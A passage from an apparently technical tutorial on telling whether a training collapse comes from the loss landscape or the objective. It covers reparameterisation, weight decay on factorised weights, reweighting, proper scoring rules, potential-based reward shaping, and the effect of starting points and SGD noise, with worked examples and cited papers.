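At γ = 0.5, the three-weight model collapses to zero, which is the global optimum of its objective. The one-weight model can represent the same numbers and does not collapse, but switching to one weight also changed the objective. An experimenter could easily misread this comparison as evidence that the three-weight model was trapped by its coordinates.

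The remedy is to write the penalty in terms of p, or to turn weight decay off in both versions. For example, if three weights start at 0.05 each with γ = 0.1, weight decay shrinks them to zero. With the one-weight penalty ½γp² instead, they stay near zero for about 20 units of time and then their product p rises to 0.91, so in this example the factors delay training but don't stop it.

Real networks multiply weights too, because each layer's output feeds the next. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, studied networks with a single output, weight decay, random noise in the hidden layers and no nonlinear functions between layers. Such a network can represent any linear function of its input, just as linear regression can. With two layers of weights, they prove that zero is the global minimum if the squared length of the average of input times label is at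 most the product of the two layers' decay strengths. Otherwise it is a saddle. With three or more layers, zero is always a local minimum. (They count hidden layers, so their depth is one less than the number of weight layers.)

They also trained nonlinear networks with two hidden layers of 32 units from a standard random start. When inputs and labels were only weakly related, the networks stayed at the zero solution, while linear regression did better. This fits the theory but is not a clean reparameterisation test, because the nonlinear networks and the regression represent different functions. Depth experiments on variational autoencoders also need to account for what else changes with depth.

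Some researchers change the objective this way on purpose. In *Deep Weight Factorization*, Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025) replace each weight in a network with a product of D factors to make many weights zero. They prove that weight decay on the factors gives the same local and global minima as penalising each original weight w in proportion to |w|^(2/D). *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization* (2026) separates the effect of factorisation from that of weight decay. In the cases it analyses, factorised training without weight decay leaves entries nonzero at any finite time, and explicit decay removes them.

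Factorising can do damage even without a penalty, because it also changes the starting point. A product of many small random numbers is usually very close to zero. When Kolb and colleagues split each weight of an image classifier into ten factors and turned weight decay off, some products started so small that they never moved, and accuracy fell. To fix this, they had to match the variance of the products to that of the original weights and also exclude factors that were too small or too large. A fair test should start both versions from the same model, or at least from similar distributions of models.

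The transformers behind current language models contain products of this kind. Their attention layers, which set how much each part of a text influences the others, multiply a key matrix by a query matrix. Weight decay on the two matrices penalises the sum of the singular values of their product, the matrix counterpart of γ|p|. This pushes the product towards low rank, meaning it uses fewer independent directions. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) found a significant loss of rank in trained networks and reports that this can harm language models. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the key-query product, but the default of 0.1 left it nearly full.

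### When a parameterisation adds no false minima

Even if the objective really is unchanged, the new coordinates may add local minima of their own. Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2022), in *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes*, worked out when this can happen. For a smooth map p = g(w) that reaches every allowed p, they prove the following:

- A point w is a global minimum exactly when g(w) is one.
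- If p is a local minimum, so is every w that maps to it. The same holds for stationary points.
- The map adds no false local minimum at w, whatever the continuous loss, exactly when it is open there. Open means that the points in any neighbourhood of w, however small, map onto every allowed p sufficiently close to g(w).
- The map adds no false stationary point at w exactly when the derivatives J reach every direction in which p is allowed to move.

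If either of the last two conditions fails, some smooth loss has a false point there. The map p = w³ is open at zero but has zero derivative there, so it can add a stationary point but not a local minimum. A product of any number of real weights is also open at zero, since small weights can give every small positive or negative product. The local minimum in the three-weight example therefore came from weight decay, since the factors alone gave only a flat saddle. The exponential meets both conditions, but only as a map onto positive scales. Squaring the coordinates of a point on the unit sphere gives probabilities, and this can replace softmax in reinforcement learning. It adds no false local minima, though it can add stationary points where a probability is zero.

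If the map from parameters to outputs is not open, it can create a trap even without any penalty. Suppose a model outputs αw² and the target is 1. At α = −1 and w = 0 the output is zero, and every nearby choice of α and w gives an output that is zero or negative, so this is a local minimum with loss ½. Gradient flow from α = −1 and w = 0.5 converges to another such minimum, at w = 0 and α ≈ −0.94. If we trained the output directly, it would rise to 1.

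Adding parameters doesn't always remove bad minima. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) proves that networks built from sums of such powers can have these minima at any width, and that the starting points leading to them fill a region of positive volume. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) studies two-layer networks trained to imitate a network of 17 units, where a little extra width removes most bad minima. Many runs with 17 or 18 units stopped at one of a few distinct losses above zero, whereas with 19 units the losses gathered near zero. Widening a network enlarges the set of models it can represent, so this is not strictly reparameterisation. But the lowest possible loss stayed the same, because 17 units are already enough for a perfect copy.

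The guarantee fails for most neural networks. Levin and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier result to show that the map from weights to functions is not open for the networks used in practice. A run may therefore stop at a local minimum in the weights that is not a local minimum among the functions the network can represent.

Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, suggest a way to look for such artefacts. They call a stationary point pure if the function is stationary among all functions the network can represent, and spurious if only the parameterisation makes it stationary. At a pure point, every other set of weights that computes the same function also has zero gradient. One can therefore test a collapsed model by switching to different weights that compute the same function and checking the gradient again. In the two-factor product, moving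 from u = v = 0 to u = 1 and v = 0 keeps the output at zero but gives a nonzero gradient, so the original point was spurious. If the gradient stays at zero, the check is inconclusive unless it covers all the equivalent weights.

For linear networks with a smooth convex loss, every local minimum that is not global is provably pure, meaning that it is also a critical point of the loss over the functions the network can represent. Multiplying layers together therefore creates saddles but no false local minima. The result allows a penalty only if it depends on the function the network computes, which excludes ordinary weight decay. It therefore doesn't conflict with the bad minimum at zero in deep linear networks trained with weight decay.

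Reparameterising has also kept gradient descent from getting stuck in practice. Matrix completion fills in the missing entries of a table by assuming that the full table has low rank. In an earlier experiment that Levin and colleagues analyse, gradient descent stopped at a poor solution when the researchers wrote the matrix as UΣVᵀ with a diagonal Σ, but not when they replaced Σ with a full symmetric matrix. The diagonal version fails the openness condition wherever two diagonal entries of Σ are equal in size, while the symmetric version satisfies it throughout the region that the algorithm visited.

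### A large-scale test: unused codes

Some image models encode each small region of a picture as a vector, replace that vector with the nearest code from a fixed-size list, and use a decoder to rebuild the picture from the codes. In codebook collapse, most of the codes go unused. A code that is never nearest gets no gradient, so it stays where it is while the used codes move toward the encoder's outputs.

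*Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces the table of codes C with a product CW, where W is a square matrix shared by all the codes. Its standard method freezes C at random values and trains only W. The JJᵀ in the earlier equation then has nonzero entries off its diagonal. If code j has gradient gⱼ, code i moves by −Σⱼ(cᵢ·cⱼ)gⱼ, where cᵢ and cⱼ are rows of C. A code with no gradient of its own therefore still moves when other codes do.

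They trained each version on ImageNet photographs with 65,536 codes of 128 numbers each. The signal-to-noise ratio rises as the squared reconstruction error falls.

| What training adjusts | Codes used | Signal-to-noise ratio (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| C, the ordinary method | 1.4% | 22.20 |
| W only, with C frozen | 100% | 24.15 |
| Both C and W | 100% | 24.04 |

Training both C and W is the proper reparameterisation test, because CW can then equal any table of codes. Freezing C allows far fewer tables, but the ordinary method could represent all of them. Both versions therefore reach solutions that the ordinary method could also represent and that have a lower reconstruction error than the collapsed model, which favours the landscape explanation. The evidence would be stronger if Zhu and colleagues had compared the complete training loss, which includes other terms.

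The paper's small demonstration appears to contradict the result, but its task needed only two codes, whereas photographs need many more. With ten codes and two slightly noisy targets, training both factors moved only the two nearest codes and left the others almost where they were. The loss still quickly fell close to zero, so using the other eight could barely have improved the objective.

*Beyond Stationarity* (2026) also explains theoretically why mapping the codebook reduces collapse. It then modifies the mapping so that training still converges to the k-means solution, where each code is the average of the encoder outputs assigned to it. Otherwise, any such remedy might bring more codes into use because it aims at a different solution.

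### What persistence and disappearance imply

When a collapse disappears after reparameterisation, we still have to compare the old and new solutions on the original objective. In the trap version of the camera loss, the new solution scores better. In the tied version, the two score the same, and the coordinates determined which one training reached. If the new solution scores worse, the new coordinates may only have hidden the collapse or slowed it down. In the version that prefers collapse, the logarithmic run has a loss of about 1/(4t), which always stays above the collapsed solution's loss of zero.

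A collapse that persists after reparameterisation is harder to interpret. A true local minimum, like a global one, stays a minimum under every smooth reparameterisation that keeps it in the set. This is why the cube root left the trap in place even though a better solution existed. Reparameterising can remove points that the old coordinates created, and it can change how many starts lead to a true minimum. A collapse that survives several changes of coordinates is therefore less likely to be an artefact of the parameterisation, but it could still be a poor local minimum of the objective.

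## Does the collapse survive when the objective is rewritten but its optimum stays put?

Changing the objective can remove a true local minimum, which a smooth reparameterisation cannot do. Two objectives can share their best solution and differ everywhere else, so a local minimum that traps training under one may not be a minimum under the other. If a collapse disappears after such a change and training reaches the shared optimum, then the collapsed solution was no better under the original objective than one that did not collapse. If the collapse is itself the shared optimum, it should persist.

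All of this depends on the optimum staying where it was. Five kinds of change can satisfy that requirement, each under its own condition.

| Change | What it preserves | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apply an increasing function to the loss | The ranking of all solutions | The function acts on the total, penalties included |
| Reweight the terms of the loss | The set of best solutions | No term is negative, some solution makes them all zero, and the weights stay positive |
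| Reweight the training examples | The set of best solutions | The same, with each example's loss as a term |
| Replace one proper scoring rule by another | The best probability forecast | The model can output the true probabilities |
| Add potential-based rewards | The ranking of policies in reinforcement learning | The rewards are differences of a function of the state |

### Why an increasing function is a weak test

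Suppose training minimises φ(L) instead of L, where φ is a function with positive slope φ′. By the chain rule, the new gradient is φ′(L)∇L. It points in the same direction as the old one, so gradient flow follows the same path at a different speed.

In the trap version of the camera loss with μ = 0.5, a run from s = 0.3 and d = 2 collapses at d ≈ 1.97. It ends at the same point if training minimises L² or log L instead of the loss L. An optimal collapse would also persist, so this test can't show whether the landscape or the objective is responsible. With finite steps the path can change, but only because rewriting the loss changes the effective learning rate. Near this collapse the loss is 0.25, so minimising log L makes each step four times as long.

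Applying the function to each example's loss separately can move the optimum. If a model must predict a single number for the targets 0, 0 and 3, the sum of squared errors is smallest at 1. Taking the square root of each squared error gives absolute errors, and their sum is smallest at 0.

### Reweighting the camera loss

The trap version is ½s²d² + ½μ(s² − 1)². Both terms are zero at s = ±1 and d = 0, and nowhere else are they zero together, so every positive μ gives the same optimum. Close to s = 0, however, gradient flow moves the scale according to

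ds/dt ≈ (2μ − d²)s.

The scale shrinks to zero when |d| is above √(2μ). Raising μ from 0.5 to 4 moves that boundary from 1 to 2.83, so the run from s = 0.3 and d = 2 now reaches the intended solution. It can't collapse at μ = 4 because it starts at a loss of about 1.84, the collapsed solution has a loss of 2, and gradient flow never increases the loss.

The trap remains for larger mismatches. With μ = 4, a run from s = 0.3 and d = 4 collapses at d ≈ 3.98. An experimenter who tried only that start would see the collapse persist and might wrongly blame the objective. Lowering μ would also mislead, because it enlarges the trap.

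In the version that prefers collapse, ½s²d² + ½λ(d − 2)², the optimum is at s = 0 and d = 2 for every positive λ. Gradient flow reaches it from any start with a nonzero scale, but the time this takes depends on λ. From s = 1 and d = 0, the scale halves in a little over 1 unit of time at λ = 1 and in about 600 units at λ = 0.01. During those 600 units the mismatch stays below 0.1, so the run looks like a success. The experimenter can detect the slow collapse by checking whether the scale and the loss are still falling.

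### Reweighting examples that the model can fit

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by a chosen weight, usually to make rare cases count for more. A model too small to fit every example will shift its errors to the examples with low weights. A model that can fit every example exactly has no errors to shift, because a loss of zero on each example stays zero under any weights.

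Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether large networks respond to importance weights. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs for 1,000 passes over the data, using 17 weightings from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end, they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random start. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine random starts, but the weights evidently mattered little.

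The effect of the example weights faded slowly. Practitioners usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes over the data, but under extreme weights its predictions took over 100 passes to settle. Adding an L2 penalty, which is weight decay written into the loss, restored some of the effect. The condition in the table explains why. No solution can bring both the fit and the penalty to zero, so the example weights can move the optimum. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same early effect and the same partial restoration.

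A model that can fit all its examples usually has many ways to do so. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) showed that example weights don't affect which perfect fit training reaches from a given start, for squared error and linear models with more parameters than examples. Each step of gradient descent adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. The weights change the amounts in that combination but not the set of parameters that training can reach from that start. If the inputs are linearly independent, that set contains exactly one perfect fit, so every weighting that brings the training error to zero ends there. They extended the result, approximately, to very wide networks trained with a small learning rate.

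Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises low confidence in the correct class. If the model can separate the classes, this loss never reaches a minimum, because greater confidence always lowers it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that, with any positive weights on the examples, a linear classifier still approaches the same boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples. The weights affect only how fast it gets there. If a linear classifier can't separate the data, the weights also change the final solution.

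Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple explanation of why weighting examples doesn't change the final boundary under cross-entropy. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and repeating an example doesn't change which boundary is farthest from its nearest example. They also show that this result depends on cross-entropy falling exponentially at high confidence. With a loss that falls more slowly, as a power of the confidence, the final boundary does depend on the weights. Both losses approach zero on the same data, so two objectives can share a lowest value without leading to the same solution. This doesn't conflict with the result for squared error, because squared error reaches its minimum at finite parameters.

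Re-weighting the loss can change the order in which a network learns even if it doesn't change where training ends. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of two others. With the ordinary loss, the network told the common digits apart by step 40, separated common from rare digits by step 150, and told the rare ones apart only at step 183. With weights that favoured the rare digits, it had learned all these distinctions about equally well by step 70.

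The proposed explanation for the delay uses a model that multiplies a classifier matrix by a matrix of freely trainable features. Starting from small values, the model learns each distinction in a time proportional to 1/(σλ), where σ measures how strongly that distinction appears in the labels and λ comes from the example weights. Without weighting, λ is 1. When common classes have ten times as many examples as rare ones, σ is about 3.16 for the distinction between two common classes and 1 for the distinction between two rare ones, so the rare distinction takes about three times as long to learn. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make σλ equal for both distinctions without changing the end point of training.

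The ordinary digit run took until step 183 to learn a distinction that the reweighted run had by step 100. An experimenter who compared the two at step 100 might conclude that the ordinary run was trapped, when it was only slow. A comparison between objectives with the same optimum therefore has to continue until both runs have settled.

### Different losses with the same solution

A scoring rule is a loss for probability forecasts, and it is proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. Squared error and log loss (cross-entropy) are both proper. If the chance of rain is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 minimizes the expected value of either loss.

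Log loss and squared error can behave very differently away from their shared optimum. Suppose a network computes its forecast by passing a number z through the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and the event always happens. At a forecast of 0.01, the slope in z has size 0.99 for log loss but only 0.02 for squared error. A network that starts with a confident wrong forecast may therefore barely move under squared error but recover quickly under log loss. That recovery would suggest that the loss landscape caused the collapse, because the best forecast is the same under both losses.

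The model has to be able to output the true probability, though. If the true probability is 0.1 and the model can only forecast 0 or 0.3, expected squared error is lower for 0. Expected log loss is lower for 0.3, because log loss is infinite when an event forecast at 0 happens.

*Are All Losses Created Equal* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2022) compared four losses that share a solution in a looser sense: cross-entropy, squared error, label smoothing (which softens the target probabilities) and focal loss (which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies well). Neural collapse, in which the class averages are equally far apart, is optimal under each of them, at least in the simplified model with freely trainable features that Ji and colleagues also used. The best forecasts differ, however, because with ten classes and a typical amount of smoothing, label smoothing sets the target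 probability for the correct class at 0.91 rather than 1.

Cross-entropy, squared error and label smoothing also provably have no bad local minima in this model. For focal loss, Zhou and colleagues prove this only where the network gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.21, although their runs from random starts always reached the optimum. They then trained image classifiers with all four losses. In a wide network trained for 800 passes, the features collapsed in the same way under each loss, and test accuracy was nearly identical. This matches the proof that the collapse is optimal under all four losses.

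Smaller networks and shorter training produced noticeable differences between the losses. Zhou and colleagues conclude that when one loss does better than another, training has not reached the shared optimum. That is reasonable for networks large enough to represent the optimum, but a small network may not be able to, and the losses can then have different best solutions.

### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

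In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions, moves between states and receives rewards. Training searches for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the largest expected total reward. Designers often add rewards for progress, called shaping, but careless shaping can change which policy is optimal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 account by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm of an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

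Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that is always safe. The designer gives each state x a potential Φ(x) and adds this reward for moving from x to x′:

F(x, x′) = γΦ(x′) − Φ(x).

Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies the value of a reward for every step of delay. Over the first T steps from x₀, the added rewards sum to

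[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(x_T) goes to zero as T grows. Every policy's expected total from x₀ then changes by −Φ(x₀), so the policies keep the same ranking. If γ is 1, every episode must eventually end, and it is simplest to give the end state a potential of zero.

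The bicycle could gain reward from a round trip because moving towards the goal was rewarded and moving away carried no penalty. Potential-based shaping subtracts that reward when the bicycle moves away again. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) describes this kind of shaping as the only additive change that preserves the optimal policies regardless of how actions lead to new states. Other additions may also be harmless in a particular environment.

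A corridor with three positions, A, B and C, shows how shaping can be used to distinguish a trap from an optimal collapse. At each position, the agent can stop, which ends the episode with no reward, or walk forward for a reward of -1. The step from C to the goal gives an additional 10. Rewards are not discounted, so walking from A to the goal gives 7 in total. The learner keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward for each action in each state. All Q-values start at zero, and the learner takes the action with the higher value, walking if there is a tie.

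The learner reaches the goal on its first attempt, but the penalty for the first step has already made its estimate for walking from A negative. Its estimate for stopping is still zero, so the policy collapses and the learner always stops at A from then on, even though walking is better.

If A, B and C have potentials of 7, 8 and 9, each step to the goal earns 0 and stopping at A earns −7, so the learner keeps walking. The potentials lower the total for walking from 7 to 0 and the total for stopping from 0 to −7, so the difference stays the same. If the final step earns 2 instead of 10, walking to the goal totals −1 without the potentials, and stopping at A is optimal. The same potentials change the totals to −8 for walking and −7 for stopping, so the learner still eventually stops at A.

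### Why shaping can amount to a new starting point

Starting the table at 7, 8 and 9 would also have kept the learner walking. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that this is true in general. Take one learner that receives shaping rewards and starts with the table Q₀, and another that receives no shaping and starts with Q₀ + Φ. Suppose that both have the same experiences and that their tables have so far changed by the same amount, Δ. After action a leads from x to x′ with reward r, the learner with shaping corrects its estimate in proportion to

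r + γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) + γ max(Q₀ + Δ)(x′) − (Q₀ + Δ)(x, a),

where the maximum is over the actions available at x′. The learner without shaping corrects its estimate in proportion to

r + γ max(Q₀ + Φ + Δ)(x′) − (Q₀ + Φ + Δ)(x, a).

Since Φ(x′) is the same for every action at x′, we can move it outside the maximum, which makes the two expressions equal. Both learners begin with Δ = 0, so their changes remain equal throughout. The potential also raises the estimates for all the actions in a state by the same amount. Any rule that depends only on differences between those estimates, as most common rules do, therefore chooses actions with the same probabilities for both learners.

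Potential-based shaping and this change of starting values are therefore the same experiment for a tabular learner. If a collapse disappears under both, the two results count as only one piece of evidence for a trap. The two experiments can differ for a neural network, because adding Φ to its initial estimates may not correspond to any ordinary choice of starting weights.

The equivalence also means that a poor potential can harm learning without moving the optimum. Wiewiora warns that when the starting values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. If a collapse appears after shaping, the potential may therefore have made the same optimum harder to reach.

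### Checking that the optimum has not moved

When a loss is a sum of nonnegative terms, the simplest check is to find a solution that brings every term to zero. The model must also be able to represent that solution closely enough, which isn't guaranteed.

Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) learn to solve a differential equation by minimising how much their output violates it. The loss usually has other terms too, such as a penalty for missing known data. The true solution brings all of them to zero, so it stays optimal when they are reweighted. But a system at rest at a fixed point also satisfies the equation exactly. *Stabilizing PINNs* (2025) points out that such a solution is always a global optimum of the equation's loss term, even if the slightest disturbance would set the system moving.

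*On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems* (2022) compared two networks on a system that starts very close to an unstable fixed point. The first trained on the physics loss alone. The second trained on the physics loss plus ten points from the true solution for 25,000 passes, then on the physics loss alone for another 25,000. For some of the closest starts, the first network gave a physically wrong answer influenced by the fixed point, yet had a lower physics loss than the second. The exact solution has zero loss, but a network only approximates it, and the remaining error can be enough to give the approximation a higher loss than a wrong answer. When every solution the network can reach has some error, the weights can affect which one is best.

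A large enough penalty on parameters can also move the optimum to zero, as it did for products of weights. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact threshold for squared error with freely trainable features. With N examples split equally among K classes, the classifier and all the features are zero at the global optimum once the product of their two penalty coefficients reaches 1/(NK). For 50,000 examples in ten classes, two equal coefficients reach this threshold at about 0.0014 each, so raising both from 0.001 to 0.002 would replace a useful optimum with total collapse.

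If algebra can't show whether the rewritten objective has the same optimum, the experimenter can score the collapsed solution and the new one on both objectives. If their order reverses, the rewrite changed the ranking, and the optimum may have moved too. Even if the order stays the same, the optimum may have moved to a third solution. Resuming training from the new solution on the original objective also helps. Like a run that starts at the intended solution, this test is informative mainly if training moves away from the starting solution.

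If rewriting the objective moves its optimum, the collapse disappearing doesn't show whether the landscape or the objective caused it. The event-camera penalty removed a collapse by making it suboptimal, and rewording a language model's instructions can likewise change which behaviour scores best. The new solution can still be compared with the collapsed one on the original objective. Temporary changes to the objective can also provide a solution for this comparison, because training ends on the original objective. For example, a variational autoencoder can be trained with a low weight on the KL term at first, which is then raised to its original value.

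## Does the collapse depend on where training starts and how large its steps are?

Training an autoencoder with a low KL weight and then restoring the weight means that training on the original objective begins from a different starting point. An experimenter can also change the starting point directly, or change the learning rate, without altering the model or the objective. If some runs then escape the collapse and finish with a lower loss, the collapsed solution was not optimal. If every run collapses, the result is harder to interpret, partly because gradient noise can pull training into a bad solution from any starting point.

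### Designs that vary the start and the steps

Experimenters can choose among five designs:

- **Many random starts.** Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how often it collapses under the usual initialisation. It reveals little about starts that this initialisation rarely produces.
- **A grid of starts.** Setting one or two starting values systematically maps the boundary between runs that collapse and runs that don't. This is practical only for a few quantities, such as the overall size of the weights or, in a variational autoencoder, the initial noise variance.
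- **A start at the intended solution.** This is informative mainly when the run leaves.
- **A separate learning rate for each factor.** A faster rate for one factor lets it adjust before the other vanishes. Some self-supervised methods depend on such a difference between one component, the predictor, and the rest of the network.
- **Batch size varied together with the learning rate.** Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples, so a higher learning rate brings both longer steps and more noise. Changing the batch size as well can separate the two.

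In all five, the final loss of every run matters as much as whether it collapsed.

### A grid of starts on the two-camera model

In the tie version of the camera loss, ½s²d², gradient flow from positive values collapses if the mismatch d starts larger than the scale s, and reaches d = 0 if s starts larger. The starting values alone determine the outcome, and the final loss is zero in every case.

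In the trap version with μ = 0.5, the start matters and the losses differ. The run from s = 0.3 and d = 2 collapses, as before, at a loss of 0.25. A run from s = 0.3 and d = 0.5 reaches s = 1 and d = 0, where the loss is zero. Here gradient flow obeys

ds/dt = s(1 − s² − d²)  and  dd/dt = −s²d.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives the exact boundary between the two outcomes:

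s² = d² ln(d²) + 1 − d²,  for d ≥ 1.

| Starting scale s | Starting mismatch d above which the run collapses |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 |
| 0.3 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1.65 |

If we draw s uniformly between 0 and 1 and d uniformly between 0 and 3, about 44% of the runs reach the intended solution. If d can be as large as 10, only about 13% do. The proportion of runs that collapse therefore depends on the initialisation as well as the loss, so it can't measure how strongly the objective favours collapse.

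In the version whose loss, ½s²d² + ½λ(d − 2)², is lowest at collapse, gradient flow reaches the collapsed solution from every start. Both slopes must be zero at a stationary point. The slope in s is sd², so either s or d must be zero. The slope in d is s²d + λ(d − 2), which equals −2λ at d = 0, so d can't be zero. The only stationary point is therefore s = 0 and d = 2, which is the collapsed solution. Every run ends there because the scale s never grows in size and the falling loss keeps d within bounds, so no run can drift to infinity.

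### Separate learning rates and the conserved quantity

Suppose the scale has learning rate η_s and the mismatch has learning rate η_d. In the tie, gradient flow becomes

ds/dt = −η_s s d²  and  dd/dt = −η_d s² d.

Multiplying the first equation by 2s/η_s and the second by 2d/η_d gives the same right-hand side, −2s²d², in both. The difference between them is therefore zero, so

s²/η_s − d²/η_d

stays constant throughout training. If it is negative, the run must end at s = 0, and if it is positive, the run must end at d = 0.

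With both rates equal to 1, this is the constant s² − d² from the reparameterisation test. It equals −3 for the start at s = 1 and d = 2, so the run collapses. Raising η_d to 8 changes the constant to 1 − 4/8 = 0.5, and the run ends at d = 0 with s² = 0.5, or s of about 0.71. From this start, the run avoids collapse when the mismatch's learning rate is more than four times the scale's.

*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) derives the same conserved quantity, up to a constant factor, for a network with one hidden neuron and a separate learning rate for each layer. This network reaches a global minimum from all but a vanishingly small set of starting weights. The starting weights and learning rates still jointly determine the path it takes and how much its internal features change along the way. Rescaling the starting weights and changing the ratio of the learning rates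 are therefore partly interchangeable, so if both remove a collapse, that is weaker evidence than the same result from two unrelated tests.

Giving each factor its own learning rate is equivalent to a simple reparameterisation. If training adjusts u, where s = 3u, the scale s moves nine times as fast as when training adjusts s directly. Stretching the coordinates can't create or remove a stationary point, but it can move the boundary between starts that lead to different ones. In the version where collapse gives the lowest loss, it can only delay collapse. For example, with λ = 1 and η_s a hundred times smaller than η_d, a run that starts at s = 1 soon settles near d = 1, at a loss of about 1, and then takes roughly a hundred units of η_d-time to lose most of its scale.

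The best ratio of learning rates between layers may depend on how long training lasts. *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers* (2026) studied linear networks over their first two updates. Equal rates gave a higher test loss than unequal ones after one update, but were locally optimal after two if the network was wide enough.

### How much a set of random starts can establish

If a proportion p of starts escape the collapse, the chance that n random starts all collapse is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the wider range of camera starts, where 13% escape, twenty runs would all collapse about 6% of the time. Even if a hundred out of a hundred runs collapse, up to about 3% of starts could still escape, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a model with millions of parameters, the starts that lead to a better solution may be far rarer than that.

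If runs from different random starts all collapse, that may only mean that the collapsed solution has a very wide basin of attraction, the set of starts from which training reaches it. Training from a deliberately chosen start, such as one near a comparison solution with a lower loss than the collapsed one, can reach solutions that runs from random starts don't.

The tie can also make runs from different starts end differently, so disagreement alone doesn't indicate a trap either. Comparing final losses distinguishes the two if the runs have settled and the difference is larger than the noise. A bad start can also leave a run that reaches the intended solution at a worse local optimum than the collapse, and then the runs that escape the collapse have the higher loss.

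### When larger steps help

Gradient flow has no step size, but actual training takes finite steps, which can jump over a boundary. In the tie, one step of gradient descent multiplies the scale by 1 − ηd² and the mismatch by 1 − ηs². Starting from s = 1 and d = 2, a learning rate of 0.25 sets the scale to exactly zero in one step. With a learning rate of 0.55, the first step overshoots zero and lands at s = −1.2 and d = 0.9, and the run then settles at d = 0 with s at about −0.635.

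Training with larger steps can also escape the trap. At a learning rate of 0.9, the run from s = 0.3 and d = 2 jumps back and forth across zero several times while the mismatch shrinks, and ends at the intended solution s = −1 and d = 0. At 0.8 it still collapses, with d at about 1.22. This fits the common expectation that training with large steps can't settle in a sharply curved minimum. But the loss is less sharply curved at collapsed points with a smaller mismatch, so training may just move from one collapsed solution to another.

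### How gradient noise can cause a collapse

Noise can have the opposite effect. Suppose that in the trap version, again with μ = 0.5, half of the examples show a mismatch of 0 and the other half a mismatch of about 1.34 metres, so that d² is 0 or 1.8. Near s = 0, an update on a single example multiplies the scale by

1 + η(1 − d²).

The average of d² is 0.9, so the average push is outwards, and the full loss falls as the scale grows from zero. Gradient flow would therefore move away from the collapse. With η = 0.5, though, one kind of example multiplies the scale by 1.5 and the other multiplies it by 0.6. One of each multiplies it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the scale usually shrinks. After 100 updates, a typical scale is about 0.5% of its starting size.

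The average scale over many runs still grows by 5% per update, because a few runs happen to grow enormously. Experimenters should therefore report how many runs collapse, or the median scale, since the average can grow even when almost every run collapses.

With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the two multipliers are 1.1 and 0.92. Their product is 1.012, so the scale grows. The scale collapses when η is between 0.25 and about 1.71. Above this range, the updates are large enough to push the scale away from zero, but the scale no longer follows the slope to a good solution.

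Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) give a starker example in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*. A single parameter w has the loss ½xw², where x is 1 or −1 + a with equal probability and a is negative. The average loss has a maximum at w = 0, so ordinary gradient descent moves away from it. With SGD at a learning rate of 1, however, any example with x = 1 sets w to exactly zero, where it stays. The chance that w is still nonzero after t steps is 2⁻ᵗ, whatever its starting value. Every start therefore leads to the local maximum, so reaching the same solution from different starts can't show that it is optimal.

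Standard guarantees that SGD escapes saddle points do not apply here. Ziyin and colleagues explain that these guarantees assume that the noise is limited in size and that some added noise persists at the saddle. In their example the noise is proportional to w, so it vanishes at the point SGD needs to escape. They also construct a case in which AMSGrad, an optimiser that adapts the step for each parameter, converges to a local maximum, so switching to an adaptive optimiser does not necessarily help.

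In a later paper, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, separate saddles where gradient noise persists from saddles where it vanishes. They started a small network at each kind. Every run began to leave the first kind immediately, but runs left the second kind only after a long delay. For a single direction with random curvature h, they prove that SGD with learning rate η converges to the point exactly when the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative. If the average curvature is negative, this happens approximately when

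η > −2E[h]/E[h²],

where E denotes an average over examples. In the camera example h is d² − 1, and the formula gives a threshold of about 0.24, close to the exact 0.25.

### Stochastic collapse in neural networks

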